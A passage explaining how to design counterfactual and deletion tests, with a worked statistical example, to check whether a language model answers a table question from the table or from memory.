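A small test can include most of these safeguards. One example uses the table for *Breakfast in America* and the question "In which month did the album come out?" The Released row gives the answer, March. The Recorded row, "May–December 1978", is a good control because it is about as long and also contains months.

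The experimenter changes the month in the Released row from March to October and, in a separate copy, the first month in the Recorded row from May to June. In both copies, the album still comes out after the band has recorded it. In each of two more copies, the experimenter deletes one of these rows. In a final copy, the experimenter replaces the Released row with "Language: English". In every prompt, the experimenter tells the model to use only the table and to reply "cannot be determined" if the answer isn't there.

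The next table shows the answers of three imaginary models.

| Table given to the model | Reads the table correctly | Answers from memory | Names the first month in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | March | March | March |
| Released changed to October | October | March | October |
| Recorded changed to June | March | March | March |
| Released deleted | cannot be determined | March | May |
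| Recorded deleted | March | March | March |
| Released replaced | cannot be determined | March | May |

Changing the release month identifies a model that relies on memory, but not one that names the first month it finds. Deleting the Released row distinguishes these two models from each other and from one that uses the table correctly. The experimenter also asks the question without the table or the instruction to use only the table, to find out whether the model knows the release month. If a model's answers vary, the experimenter needs to run each version several times.

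One table can't show how often a model fails, so the experimenter repeats the design on, say, 100 tables and compares the two deletions within each table. The results might look like this:

| | Answer changed after the irrelevant deletion | Answer stayed after the irrelevant deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed after the relevant deletion | 4 | 58 |
| Answer stayed after the relevant deletion | 3 | 35 |

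The answer changed after 62 of the relevant deletions and 7 of the irrelevant ones, a difference of 55 points. Let b be the 58 tables where only the relevant deletion changed the answer, c the 3 where only the irrelevant one did, and n the number of tables. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(61 − 30.25) / 100 ≈ 0.055

The true difference is therefore probably between 44 and 66 points, and this model clearly responds to the relevant rows in particular.

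For the remaining 38 tables, the answer stayed the same even though the row it needed was missing. Suppose the model could answer 50 of the 100 questions without a table, and 33 of the 38 unchanged answers were to those questions. It then kept its answer for 66% of the facts it knew and 10% of those it didn't, which is good evidence that it answered from memory when the row was missing. If the 38 were spread evenly over known and unknown facts, memory would be a poor explanation, and the experimenter should next check whether another row reveals the answer.
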